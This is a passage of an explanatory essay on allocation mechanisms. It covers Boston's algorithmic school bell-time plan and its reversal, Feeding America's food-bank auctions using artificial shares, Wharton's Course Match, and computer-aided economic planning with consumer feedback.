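Chang's explanation fits what parents said. Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother, told the School Committee she already couldn't afford after-school care for her five children. Another parent, quoted in WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*, said a 2 o'clock finish would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work. The district would have saved money on buses while families paid for the extra childcare. One elementary school charged $325 a month per child for after-school care. If earlier finishes had added $150 a month per child for ten months of the year, the extra cost for 10,000 children would have cancelled a saving of $15 million.

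The formula could have included disruption. The MIT team's technical appendix lists a penalty for moving a school away from its current time among the possibilities it explored with the district. A penalty proportional to the size of the move would count one school moving from 9:30 to 7:15 as much as nine schools each moving by 15 minutes, while a penalty proportional to the square of the move would count it as much as 81 such schools. Wu's demand that no school move by more than an hour from one year to the next would have been a simple constraint. Whatever weight the district gave to stability, it was too small to prevent moves of more than two hours. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes, the schedule improved on other measures at the expense of something people valued.

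A penalty for each school would still have been crude, because the same change in hours can force one parent out of her job and suit her neighbour. Some families would have had to follow as many as three different bus schedules. The district could presumably have found siblings in its own records and added a penalty for giving different hours to schools that share many families. It would have had to ask parents about their jobs, though some had already told it. The November slides list the need for more care before and after school as a theme of the public meetings, and quote a parent who wanted a late finish in order to work until five. The district therefore had this knowledge in explicit form three weeks before the vote.

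The survey could not have shown the size of the problem, because it asked how people felt about particular start times, not about changing from their current one. The old timetable was mediocre by the survey's measure. At one school that started at 7:30, only 17 per cent of parents named that time as their favourite. But once a family has arranged work and childcare around one start time, a change may leave it worse off, even if it would once have preferred the new time. The district could have asked parents what they would have to rearrange if their own school moved from 9:30 to 7:15. Still, the survey had shown that most parents wanted a start between 8:00 and 8:30, and one mother complained that the district had asked for parents' preferences and then done as it pleased.

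### Did the old timetable's winners stop the plan?

The old timetable favoured white and wealthier families with young children, and they were prominent among the protesters. GBH described the audience at the School Committee meeting as mostly white. *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, reports that members of the MIT team noticed that most critics came from richer parts of the city. People who stood to gain were quieter. The Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* reports that when the district dropped the plan, the teachers' union said the news would be hard for many schools that finished after 4:10 and for families pleased with later high school start times.

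But privilege does not explain all of the opposition. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, and two other groups also opposed the plan. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, they argued that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with little flexibility, so the same change would be harder on them. The district's own figures also show more Black and Latino elementary pupils starting before 8:00 under the plan, along with many more white pupils.

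The district's plan made the racial groups more equal partly by giving early starts to more young children in all of them. This would not have counted as a loss under the equity measure in the MIT appendix, which is the squared difference between two groups' average costs. If the averages rise from 2 and 4 to 5 each, the measure falls from 4 to 0. Chang said that race had played no part in the scheduling, so this measure may not have shaped the timetable, but the district defended the result by a similar standard. The plan did better across all ages, with about 54 per cent of students in each major racial group due to start between 8:00 and 9:00, compared with 39 per cent of white students before. Teenagers presumably would have received most of that gain.

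### Who may set the weights?

Joichi Ito, an MIT professor quoted in The Regulatory Review, thought that people would have viewed the new schedule more favourably on the whole if they had understood its aims. This is probably true of some people. The civil-rights groups, for instance, supported later start times for high schools throughout, but they also rejected 7:15 starts for the youngest children and the district's idea of equity. A clearer explanation would not have changed either objection.

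There is good evidence that families had too little say. The public meetings had not shown them how their own schools' hours would change. According to the slides, the district had engaged about 20,000 people, but that total included more than 10,000 website views. The School Committee approved a policy listing aims for the timetable to optimise, so the public debated a summary beforehand and families discovered the details afterwards. They had no procedure for challenging the result. Goodman suggests that the district could have let people try an early version of the model and see how a change at one school would affect the others. This would probably have exposed the two-hour moves while officials could still alter the weights.

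Bertsimas and colleagues wrote that their method lets leaders decide by an "objective standard agreed upon by the community" instead of the whims of special interests. But the community had agreed, at most, on the aims. People who all want teenagers to sleep longer can still disagree about how many parents should have to change their working hours for it. Whoever chooses the weights for those aims decides that question, and the researchers rightly left the choice to the district. Some parents then questioned whether the district answered to them. According to Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All*, the City Council held a hearing a year later on replacing the appointed School Committee with an elected one. An elected committee would face the same trade-offs, but voters could remove its members.

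In 2007, Boston let ten high schools choose a start time between 7:45 and 8:30 (Gewertz 2007). This imposes nothing on those schools, but when schools share buses, one school's choice can raise costs for others. Education Next notes that a growing number of districts have changed their hours successfully, and recommends long notice and help with childcare. Boston gave nine months' notice of its optimised schedule. More notice and a limit on large changes to start times might have saved a weaker version of the plan, but the district never published one to test this.

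### The routes that stayed

The bus routes caused no comparable revolt because they did not change school hours or lengthen the average ride or walk. It also helped that, as with the plywood trust, few people disputed the planners' goal of using fewer buses within limits on walking and riding. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later paper on the project, reports that the district used the algorithm for a second year.

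The district has since made its start times more uniform. The City of Boston reported in 2025 that almost all schools now start at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that most buses can make three runs each morning. Wu, who had led the opposition on the council, was mayor by then. In the MIT team's simulations, allowing more start times around 8:30 would save only another 1 or 2 per cent. But teenagers at schools that open at 7:30 still start an hour earlier than paediatricians recommend.

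Parents now complain mainly about late buses. The MIT model treated travel times as known in advance and added a margin of 10 or 15 minutes at each school, which helps with ordinary traffic but not with a missing driver. According to the City of Boston's *Getting Our Future Out of Traffic*, 94 per cent of buses were on time in March and June 2025, but about 1,500 students arrived late each day. Wintersmith (2026) reports in *Boston Public School parents rail about late school buses at hearing* that the district's head of transport was trying to hire and train more drivers. In September 2026 the superintendent told Boston 25 News that the previous school year had ended at 95 per cent, the state's benchmark. At that rate, each child would have about one late bus a month if delays were random, but some children would be late almost every day if the delays were concentrated on the same few routes.

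## Food banks and business students: letting recipients bid

Boston's survey let parents rate every start time as highly as they liked, so the district could not tell a mild wish from a pressing need. A bidder with a fixed budget cannot bid high on everything, because whatever she bids on one thing she cannot spend on another. Two American organisations have used artificial money to set such budgets. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks, has let them bid for it since 2005. The Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, gives students budgets for courses, and a computer buys the courses on their behalf.

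### A queue ordered by need

Before 2005, Feeding America offered each truckload of food to the food bank at the head of a queue. Canice Prendergast, who helped to replace this rule, describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). The charity gave each bank a Goal Factor, roughly the number of poor people in its area compared with the national average. The bank that had received least relative to its Goal Factor came first. It had four to six hours to accept the load and had to pay for collecting it. If it refused, the charity offered the load to the next bank, but generally still counted the load against the bank that had refused it. Feeding America penalised refusals because donors wanted their warehouses cleared and it needed a bank to take each load.

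The rule was meant to give every client an equal weight of food, and it did. A bank with 1 per cent more need received 1.01 per cent more pounds of food. But a pound of crisps counted as much as a pound of peanut butter, and the formula ignored food from other donors. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the banks' food and knew little about the rest. It once offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Works in Progress' *How market design can feed the poor* reports that warehouses in Alaska received five-gallon buckets of pickles. Eggs sent to a bank with full refrigerators would probably go to waste.

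Any food bank director could have told Feeding America what was in her refrigerators that morning. Hayek based his argument for prices on scattered, short-lived facts like this. Prendergast calculates that the charity could also have improved its formula somewhat by sending the banks with the highest Goal Factors less food but of better quality. But he thinks that, with the information the charity had, treating all food banks alike was already close to the best central rule.

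### Bidding in shares

The committee that redesigned the system had eight food bank directors, three Feeding America staff and four academics from the University of Chicago, including Prendergast. Many directors distrusted markets. "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," John Arnold of Western Michigan told Prendergast. Feeding America knew that charging for food would show which banks wanted it most, but it feared that banks in rich areas, which raise more money, would get the best loads.

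The committee's solution was a currency called shares, which banks cannot exchange for dollars. Feeding America distributes shares in proportion to Goal Factor, so the old formula still determines how much each bank can claim, but banks choose the food themselves.

About 50 truckloads come up for auction on a typical weekday, each with 25,000 to 30,000 pounds of food. Banks submit sealed bids online by noon or 4 pm, and the highest bidder wins. At midnight Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day among all the banks in proportion to their Goal Factors. If the banks spent 10,000 shares in total, a bank with 1 per cent of the total Goal Factor receives 100, so if it spent 600 that day, it ends 500 down. The supply of shares grows at the same rate as the total supply of food. This keeps prices steady, so a bank can use last month's pasta price to decide what to bid.

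Bids can be negative, down to −2,000 shares. Suppose nobody much wants a truckload of fizzy drinks, and one bank bids −800 while another bids −300. The second bank wins and receives 300 shares for taking the load. The load thus goes to the bank that minds it least, whereas under the queue Feeding America had to press banks to take such loads. About 11 per cent of loads needed such payments in the first two years, and only 5 per cent in 2010 and 2011.

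Winners pay what they bid. Prendergast argued for charging the winner the second-highest bid instead, to reduce the need for strategy, but the other committee members thought it more important that everyone could understand the rule. Under the rule they chose, a bank that values a load at 5,000 shares but expects no rival to go above 3,000 will bid just over 3,000, so bids are only a rough guide to how much banks value the loads.

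Many of the details protect small food banks, some of which have only a handful of employees:

- Feeding America posts each load at least two hours before bidding closes, and bids are sealed, so a large bank gains nothing by having someone watch the screen and outbid others at the last second.
- Several banks can bid together and split a truckload.
- Banks with a below-median Goal Factor can borrow shares without interest to buy an expensive load. At least half of their nightly shares then go towards the debt until they have repaid it.
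- A bank can ask a Feeding America employee to bid for it.
- A committee of three directors can grant extra shares to a bank with needs that the Goal Factor misses, for example after a large local factory closes.

The banks used some of these much more than others. From 2008 to 2011, about 11 per cent of all winning bids involved credit. Among banks entitled to credit, the share was almost a quarter. Joint bids made up at most 2 per cent. Directors handed over their bidding only when they went on holiday, and nobody asked the fairness committee for a hearing. Prendergast infers that the fears for small banks were unfounded. The small banks' later purchases are stronger evidence for this than the absence of appeals, which is weak evidence.

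### What the prices revealed

Under the queue system, a pound of any food had counted the same. In the auctions of 2005 to 2011, fresh produce sold for less than 8 per cent of the price of the median type of food, while cereal, pasta and nappies sold for more than three times the median price. A food bank could buy 49 pounds of produce for the price of one pound of cereal.

No supermarket has price ratios like these. The food banks already had so much produce from other donors that more of it was worth almost nothing to them, whereas cereal was scarce everywhere. The prices reflected what the banks had in stock, not a dislike of vegetables among hungry people. Feeding America had never been able to find out what was on the banks' shelves, but bidding allowed prices to reflect it without any bank having to report its stocks.

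Prendergast divides food into types that are more expensive and less expensive than average, and calls a food bank "food rich" if it buys more than the average amount of the more expensive types. At auction prices, a pound of the more expensive food is worth almost 7 pounds of the cheaper food. The table shows average pounds per food bank per year, assuming both groups spend all their shares.

| | Cheap food | Dear food |
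|---|---|---|
| Old queue, all banks | 1,910,000 | 573,000 |
| Auction, food-rich banks | 1,150,000 | 685,000 |
| Auction, food-poor banks | 2,300,000 | 514,000 |

Both the food-rich and the food-poor banks could have bought the mix of food they received under the queue, but chose not to. In practice, the food-rich banks left many of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. With this effect included, the food-poor banks received 66 per cent more of the cheap food than under the queue and 10 per cent more of the expensive food. Arnold, the socialist, became one of the auction's keenest users and concentrated on the cheaper goods.

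The labels are a little circular, since a food bank is classed as food rich based on what it buys, not on an inspection of its warehouse. But it is hard to think of a better explanation for a charity turning down tonnes of free vegetables.

A one-off survey of the banks' other donors could have done the same job as the auctions if the differences between banks were permanent. When Prendergast looks at two-month periods instead of five years, he finds much larger differences in what banks buy, and he concludes that much of the auction's value lies in temporary rebalancing. However, in a draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2016) attributes more than 80 per cent of the gain from reallocation to permanent differences. If the draft is right, a better-informed formula could have achieved much of the benefit, though Feeding America would have had to persuade the food-rich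 banks to admit that they had plenty of food.

### How large were the gains?

The published version of that paper, Prendergast (2022), *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year. Food banks also chose closer loads, which saved another $16 million in transport. Small food banks acquired 72 per cent more pounds per client than large ones, with little nutritional loss. Donations rose by over 100 million pounds.

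The transport saving is probably the most reliable of these figures, because it depends mainly on distances. To value the reallocation, Prendergast had to estimate the banks' preferences with a model. He explains in the draft that nobody could observe the banks' other food and that the gain had no natural unit. Different versions of the model have given quite different answers. Prendergast also helped to design the system he is assessing.

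The rise in donations has more than one possible cause. Supply grew by 50 million pounds in the first seven months, on a base of about 140 million, and Feeding America would plausibly accept more food once it could place it quickly. The banks also put about 12 million pounds of their own surplus up for auction each year, in return for shares. But Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, less than two months after the auctions began, and may have prompted some of the giving.

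The bids came from food banks, which supply the public through pantries and soup kitchens, so a director who bids for cereal is acting on her own idea of what clients want. She is much closer to clients than Feeding America is, and she sees what they leave behind, but the auctions still replaced a guess made in one national office with about 210 local guesses.

### A market inside a computer

Prendergast says artificial money suited the food banks because more than a million pounds of food arrive every day and the banks expect to be bidding for years. A bank that loses a bid today can save its shares for another day. Students cannot wait, because they need a complete timetable before term starts. Wharton used to run a Bidding Points Auction, in which students bid points for courses. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022) note in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* that such auctions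 treat leftover points as if students valued them, and that the resulting allocations are neither efficient nor fair.

Its replacement, Course Match, is based on a theory the economist Eric Budish published in 2011. Each student gives every course a value from 0 to 100 and can add an adjustment from −200 to 200 for any pair. If she gives Corporate Finance 80 and Valuation 70 but thinks they overlap, she might enter an adjustment of −50, so that a schedule with both counts for 100 instead of 150. Her values and adjustments form her preference function. The computer looks for a set of course prices at which every student can have the best schedule she can afford and every course has the right number of takers.

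The budgets are slightly unequal. Suppose that two students with 100 tokens each want the last seat in a popular course. At any price up to 100 they both buy it, and at any higher price neither does, so no price fills exactly one seat. If one of them has 101 tokens, she gets the seat at a price of 100.5. The other student still has all 100 of her tokens, which give her a strong claim on other courses. In theory, she may envy her classmate's schedule, but she would not if one course were removed from it.

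Even with unequal budgets, there may be no prices that fill every course exactly, because seats are indivisible and students want combinations. Budish proved that there are always prices that come close. If *z* is the number of students too many or too few in each course, then

√(sum of all *z*²) ≤ ½√(*σm*)

where *m* is the number of courses and *σ* is twice the largest number of courses a student can take, or *m* if that is smaller. With 25 courses and schedules of up to five, the limit is about 7.9. Every course could be off by one student, which gives √25 = 5, but not every course by two, which gives 10. The limit doesn't grow with the number of students, so in a large school the errors are relatively small.

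But classrooms cannot hold extra students, so Course Match repeatedly raises the price of whichever course is most overfull until none is. It then increases all the budgets slightly and lets students, one after another, buy any seats that the higher prices left empty.

For each set of prices, the computer must solve a separate optimisation problem for every student. The whole computation used to take about a day on a large cluster. In 2023, Budish and others published a faster method that takes under ten minutes on a laptop, and in every real case so far it has filled the courses without the two further steps.

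Course Match therefore combines the two approaches that Lange and Mises's followers argued over. A central computer optimises separately for each student, using the student's own objective, so nobody at Wharton has to decide how much a seat in Corporate Finance is worth to the school. Prices coordinate the results, as in Lange's scheme, but the computer tests them against reported preferences.

Students also have little reason to lie. In a large class, one student's numbers hardly affect the prices, and at given prices she does best by reporting what she really wants. The original version allowed one kind of manipulation, which its designers found in 2023 and blocked with an additional rule.

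### Could students say what they wanted?

*Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2022) describes a laboratory test of Course Match on Wharton students, run before the school adopted it. Each session had about 20 students and 25 courses, with five courses to a schedule. The students entered their values, received a schedule, and then chose between pairs of schedules. If their values were accurate, they should have chosen the schedule with the higher total.

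Students chose the schedule with the higher total, based on the values they had entered, in 84 per cent of the comparisons that Soumalias and colleagues report. In the other 16 per cent, they chose the schedule with the lower total, and the median gap was 13 per cent. For example, a student whose values added up to 300 for one schedule and 260 for another might choose the second. On average, students entered values for only half of the 25 courses and adjusted about one of the 300 possible pairs. The median student adjusted none. Some may have had simple preferences, but thinking about 300 pairs is also tedious.

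Despite these errors, 42 per cent of the students preferred their Course Match schedule to the one they would have had from the points auction, 32 per cent preferred the auction's, and the rest were indifferent. Only about 57 per cent of those with a preference therefore favoured Course Match. The students also found Course Match fairer. Budish and Kessler concluded that students could report their preferences accurately enough for Course Match to improve on the auction, and Wharton adopted it.

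### Letting a computer choose the questions

Soumalias and colleagues propose to reduce the errors by asking students to compare a few whole schedules after they fill in the form. Frisch had questioned his civil servant in a similar way, but here software picks each question based on the earlier answers. It trains a small neural network on each student's numbers, uses it to predict her favourite affordable schedules, and asks her to choose between two of them. Then it retrains the network and asks again.

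They illustrate this with a student who can take two of four courses. With her budget scaled to 100 tokens, courses A and B cost 60 each and C and D cost 30 each, so she can afford any pair except A with B. All of her reported values are slightly wrong.

| | A | B | C | D | Best affordable pair | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | A and C | 135 |
| Reported values | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | B and D | 110 |
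| After question 1 | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | A and D | 125 |
| After question 2 | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | A and C | 135 |

The first question is whether she prefers B and D to A and D, the two pairs with the highest reported totals. She chooses A and D, so the computer raises its estimate for A and lowers the one for B. The second question compares A and D with A and C. She chooses A and C, which is her best pair. The estimates are still wrong, but they now rank all the affordable pairs correctly, which is enough for the mechanism to work.

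When there are many courses, the software keeps a ranked list of the schedules a student has already compared. To place a new schedule, the student compares it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Twenty-five answers are enough to rank at least ten schedules, which gives the student's preference within each of the 45 possible pairs.

Soumalias and colleagues tested the method on simulated students whose errors resembled those in Budish and Kessler's experiment. In the table, 100 is the average value students would get if the computer knew their preferences perfectly.

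| | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Students choose in random order | 76.5 | 30.3 |
| Course Match | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| Course Match plus 10 random questions | 79.9 | 42.2 |
| Course Match plus 10 chosen questions | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| Course Match plus 20 chosen questions | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Course Match without reporting errors | 98.8 | 72.7 |

In this simulation, the average student loses about a fifth of the attainable value to reporting errors. Asking ten well-chosen questions recovers more value than the school gains by switching from a random order to Course Match, while asking ten random questions recovers almost none. If only one student answers the well-chosen questions, she gets a schedule she likes better in 78.5 per cent of cases and one she likes less in 10.4 per cent.

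The last row also suggests that values for individual courses and pairs of courses can express nearly everything that matters. This depends on how the researchers generated the preferences, and real students may care about combinations of three or four courses in ways the simulation leaves out. The main results assume that students never make a mistake when comparing two schedules, although the gains remained high in a further test with many wrong answers. Soumalias and colleagues suggest a trial at a real school as a next step.

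### When the manner of asking changes the ranking

Calling the 16 per cent "errors" assumes that the choices were right and the numbers wrong. Psychologists have known for decades that the two can differ systematically. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets with similar average winnings. A typical pair is:

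- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1;
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50.

Both bets are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the first when they have to pick one, but put a higher price on the second when asked what each is worth to them. No single preference function fits both answers. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless answers or weak incentives explained this, and in 1979 they published experiments designed to discredit the finding. The reversals persisted when people played for real money. A common explanation is that people focus on the $16 when setting a price and on the odds when choosing.

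Students report their preferences to Course Match as numbers, but they answer the follow-up questions by choosing between schedules. If they behave like the gamblers, training the software on their choices will give them schedules that fit those choices better, but it won't by itself show that the choices reflect what they really want. Soumalias and colleagues argue that people make fewer mistakes when comparing options because it takes less mental effort than assigning a number. Comparing schedules is also closer to the actual decision, since a student will have to attend a whole schedule. These are good reasons to favour choices, but a more direct test would be to ask students at the end of term which schedule they would have wanted.

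Food bank directors may be less prone to preference reversals than gamblers in a laboratory, because they bid on similar loads every week and live with the results. These conditions are close to those under which Kornai thought it made sense to speak of a preference at all. Wharton's students are further from them, since they choose a timetable only a few times.

### Equal budgets in place of effective demand

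A common objection to markets is that they respond only to demand backed by money. Suppose that two food banks serve the same number of people, but one raises $5 million a year and the other $1 million. If each would spend a thousandth of its income on a truckload of cereal, the first would bid $5,000 and the second $1,000. The richer bank would get the cereal even if both wanted it equally. If they instead bid with shares, allotted equally per client, their bids would be the same. If one bank already had more cereal in stock, it would bid less, and the load would go to the bank that was short.

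Prices can therefore gather scattered knowledge without weighting wants by wealth, provided that someone else distributes the money. In his 2016 draft, Prendergast also shows that, in a model where no bank is large enough to influence prices, giving banks equal shares of the money per client leads to the most efficient distribution of all their food, including food that never goes to auction.

Someone still has to decide what counts as treating bidders equally. The Goal Factor does not give a food bank extra shares if its clients have been hungry for longer. At Wharton, a student who needs a course for a job she has already accepted gets no more tokens than one who is just curious about it. A bid shows how much of a fixed budget someone would give up for something, but equal bids may come from bidders with very different needs. Feeding America and Wharton each set their own rule for dividing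 the budget, so their priorities still shape the outcome, though much less than if they had also chosen the food and the timetables.

Food banks bid with shares, but they often charge real money to the pantries and soup kitchens they supply. A pantry with no funds may therefore go without cereal that its food bank won.

Equal budgets are easy to arrange in these two cases because the budgets are not a reward for producing anything. Donors give food for other reasons, so a high price for cereal does not lead a manufacturer to make more of it for the food banks. The school decides how many seats to offer before the computer sets any prices. In a whole economy, incomes also draw people into particular jobs, so a planner who made everyone's budget equal would need another way to get unpleasant or difficult work done.

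## Plans corrected by what consumers take

Food banks bid for what donors send, but economic planners must also decide what to produce. In 1993 Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell proposed using shoppers' purchases to correct these decisions. Planners would guess the proportions in which people want goods, put the goods on sale, and change the proportions according to what people pay, so they would not need the right objective function at the start.

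### Labour tokens and two adjustments

People earn a token for each hour they work, and shops cancel the tokens they receive, so tokens do not circulate like money. The planners calculate each good's labour value, which is the number of hours it takes to make, including the hours that went into its materials and machines. They then repeat four steps:

1. Order consumer goods whose total labour value equals the hours that the overall plan allots to consumption.
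2. Sell them at prices that clear the stock, charging more for goods that run short and less for goods that pile up.
3. Divide each good's price by its labour value.
4. Order more of the goods for which this ratio is above average, and fewer of those for which it is below.

Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, call this a double control loop because planners first adjust prices to the stock, then adjust the next order to those prices.

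Suppose a chair has a labour value of 10 hours, 6 for the joiner's work and 4 for the wood and tools. People would buy 1,200 chairs at 10 tokens each, and 100 fewer for every token added to the price. The ratio of price to labour value averages 1 across all goods, and the planners change each order by half the percentage gap between the good's price and its labour value.

| Round | Chairs on sale | Price that clears them | Price ÷ labour value | Next order |
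|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 11 | 1.1 | 1,155 |

The order keeps rising in smaller steps until 1,200 chairs sell at 10 tokens each. The first 100 extra chairs need 1,000 hours of work, which the planners take from goods that sell for less than their labour value, without anyone having to decide how many chairs are worth one coat.

The ratio compares how long people are willing to work for a product with how long it takes to make. Someone who pays 12 tokens for a chair, for example, is willing to work 12 hours for something that takes 10 hours to make. To keep this comparison accurate, Cockshott and Cottrell would tax every worker a fixed sum instead of a percentage, so that an extra hour of work always earns a whole token. They also point out that a capitalist firm can raise its profit by cutting wages, whereas a socialist enterprise could not improve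 its ratio that way.

Orders may never settle if planners adjust them too sharply. If they changed each order by twice the percentage gap between price and labour value, they would go from 1,000 chairs to 1,400, then to 840, then to about 1,445, and the swings would continue. Warehouse stocks would absorb some of these swings. Shoppers might also help, because each chair's label shows its labour value, and anyone who sees a price of 12 next to a value of 10 has a reason to wait. Shalizi notes in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* that stocks can sometimes guide producers just as well as prices do.

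The first adjustment is Lange's trial and error, but Cockshott and Cottrell apply it only to consumer goods. The planners calculate which machines and materials each enterprise needs and allocate them, so enterprises do not buy them.

### Shadow prices in place of labour values

Labour values leave out the scarcity of raw materials, as Mises objected. The political theorist Jan Philipp Dapprich worries in *Optimal Planning with Consumer Feedback* (2023) that they may also take too little account of environmental damage. His doctoral thesis, *Rationality and Distribution in the Socialist Economy* (2020), had already proposed a remedy that keeps both adjustments but measures cost differently.

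Like Kantorovich, Dapprich's planners start with target proportions and use linear programming to make as many complete sets of goods as possible. Each product's cost is its shadow price, which Dapprich calls its opportunity cost and rescales to compare with token prices. In Dapprich's example, 1,000 units of beer and 1,000 of lemonade sell out at 1 token per unit, but beer has an opportunity cost of 1.1 and lemonade 0.9. The planners therefore lower the target for beer and raise the one for lemonade.

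The two measures of cost can lead to very different plans when emissions are limited. Suppose goods A and B each take an hour to make, but A emits 3 kilograms of carbon dioxide and B emits 1. The limit is 1,000 kilograms, labour is plentiful, and people always spend half their tokens on each good. If the target is one A for every B, the planners can make 250 of each. The two goods then sell at the same price and have the same labour value, so planners who go by labour values see no reason to change the plan. But each A uses three times as much of the emissions limit as each B, so its opportunity cost is three times as high. Planners who go by opportunity cost will shift production towards B until A sells for three times as much. They end up with about 167 A and 500 B, which is a third more goods for the same emissions.

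Dapprich tested this with a computer simulation of three tiny economies, each with two consumer products and an energy supply. In each period, the program calculated an optimal plan, let simulated consumers spend their tokens, moved prices towards the level that would clear the stock, and adjusted the target. He compared the two measures of cost over 20 periods, with and without a limit on emissions.

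In the first economy, which had only one way to make each product, the two versions produced the same output until Dapprich imposed the limit. In the second, which had two ways to make each product, they gave almost identical results even with the limit. They diverged again in the third, where he removed one of the methods for making A. He concludes that opportunity cost sometimes, but not always, leads to a stronger shift towards products with a smaller carbon footprint. The second economy was probably an exception because cleaner methods often take more labour, so when planners switch to them, the labour values of dirty products rise too.

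The simulation shows that planners can adjust production to demand without a market for machines, at least when they already know every production method. But the shoppers were part of the program, and Dapprich had given them definite wants. He also had to choose a rule for how much to change prices and targets each time. Simple rules worked in the simulation, but he expects good ones would be hard to find for a real economy.

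Shadow prices add another difficulty because they can jump. In the workshop with two machines, making one more X means making one fewer Y as long as the target is below three X for every two Y. Above that ratio, it means making two fewer. If shoppers pay 1.5 times as much for an X as for a Y, the planners will raise the share of X past that ratio, find that its shadow price is now twice that of Y, and lower the share again. Small steps would keep the target close to three to two, which is the best ratio in this case, but large steps would waste a lot of output.

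### What purchases leave out

Planners can learn from purchases about goods already on sale, but not about products that no shop has yet offered. According to Dapprich and Greenwood, the economist Robert Murphy argued that planners would have to consider infinitely many possible products, including holidays on Mars, which no computer could do. Cottrell, Cockshott and Greg Michaelson replied that entrepreneurs in a market cannot consider infinitely many products either, since there are finitely many entrepreneurs with finitely many ideas.

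Their reply resolves the problem of infinity, but a practical problem remains. In a market, someone with an odd idea needs to persuade only one of many investors, whereas in a planned economy she needs to persuade someone with the authority to allot labour and materials to a product with no sales record. Dapprich and Greenwood suggest that engineers could develop products before planners had thought of them. This would work better if many separate bodies could fund trials, so that one official's refusal did not prevent a product from being tried.

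Consumers don't buy flood walls, so planners cannot use sales to decide how much wall to build. Sales are also a poor guide to investments that last for decades. A power station that takes ten years to build and then runs for forty will serve many people who are now too young to buy anything. Cockshott and Cottrell propose that citizens vote on how much of national income to invest, but that vote would leave open whether to build power stations or railways. For emissions and coal reserves, Dapprich suggests calculating the best plan under several different limits and letting people compare the results, much as Kornai offered politicians a range of efficient plans. Dapprich regards the choice among them as political and ethical.

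The scheme also needs a rule for incomes, because whoever has more tokens has more influence on the plan. Dapprich favours equal incomes. P2P Foundation's *Rationality and Distribution in the Socialist Economy*, a page of extracts from the thesis, gives his reason, taken from the economist Abba Lerner. Suppose two people share 20 tokens, and each additional token benefits its owner less than the one before. One person gets twice as much benefit as the other from the same number of tokens, but the planners cannot tell which. If they give 15 tokens to one and 5 to the other, they are as likely to favour the wrong person as the right one. Compared with an equal split, a wrong guess reduces the total benefit by more than a right guess increases it, so equal shares give the highest expected total benefit.

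Dapprich would also let people exchange tokens for leisure, so in practice their incomes would depend closely on their hours. Neither his rule nor paying one token per hour worked ensures that unpleasant work gets done. Planners could pay miners more than gardeners, but then miners' tastes would count for more in deciding what to produce.

### The Austrian reply

Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela described such proposals in 2023 as "putting an old wine into an irrelevant new bottle". They made the familiar argument that planners cannot tell which methods are worth their cost, and also objected that Dapprich and Cockshott had not explained how planners would discover consumers' preferences as conditions change.

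Dapprich and Greenwood answer that optimisation itself identifies the methods worth their cost. Planners can calculate a new plan when conditions change, perhaps every day if Cockshott is right that a supercomputer would need only 22 minutes. They would discover consumers' preferences from changes in what people buy.

Their most interesting argument is that planners could publish the shadow prices and let Hayek's man on the spot respond to them. A plant manager who saw that copper had become expensive could draw on what he knew about his own machines to use less of it, without putting that knowledge into words. This is a good reply to the claim that planning must bring all knowledge to the centre. It also brings the scheme closer to Hayek, since the manager responds to a price just as the canner did when tin became scarce.

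The manager still needs a reason to look for savings and report them. Cockshott and Cottrell suggest that engineers register possible production methods with the planners, stating the inputs and expected output. Since the planners might later ask her to run the method, an engineer would have reason not to exaggerate its merits, but also reason to understate them, like the Soviet managers who hid capacity to get easier targets. Dapprich and Greenwood acknowledge that neither proposal covers incentives in much detail. They suggest rewarding innovators with extra consumer goods or relying on different social norms, and expect the debate to turn increasingly to incentives.

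They also concede that Dapprich's model plans only total outputs and inputs for each sector, not the daily production of individual factories. Planning in that much detail would require far more data and computing time, while leaving it to the factories would mean trusting their managers to respond correctly to shadow prices.

The Austrian argument against planning remains stronger for methods that nobody has tried. This problem is less serious if many people in a planned economy would have the means and motive to propose new methods.

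### A simulated planner against simulated markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with an ordinary market and an improved one, which had larger reserves and steadier prices, in computer-generated economies of 150 sectors. A separate part of the program scored each result for 11 kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, pollution and violations of rights. Over ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the improved one. The planner also scored better than both markets in all of 100 further economies.

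However, Fernández Salguero also found that the program's design favoured the planner. It assigned 140 firms at random to the 150 sectors, so in a typical economy about 60 sectors had no firm, and no firm could move into them. In a real market, a sector with customers and no suppliers would be an obvious opportunity. The program also fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero.

The program also miscounted the planner's output, as the earlier example of steel and coal can show. If builders need 100 tonnes of steel and the mills make 110, the mines use 22 tonnes to dig the coal and the builders get only 88. The program would have compared the full 110 tonnes with the builders' 100 and found no shortage.

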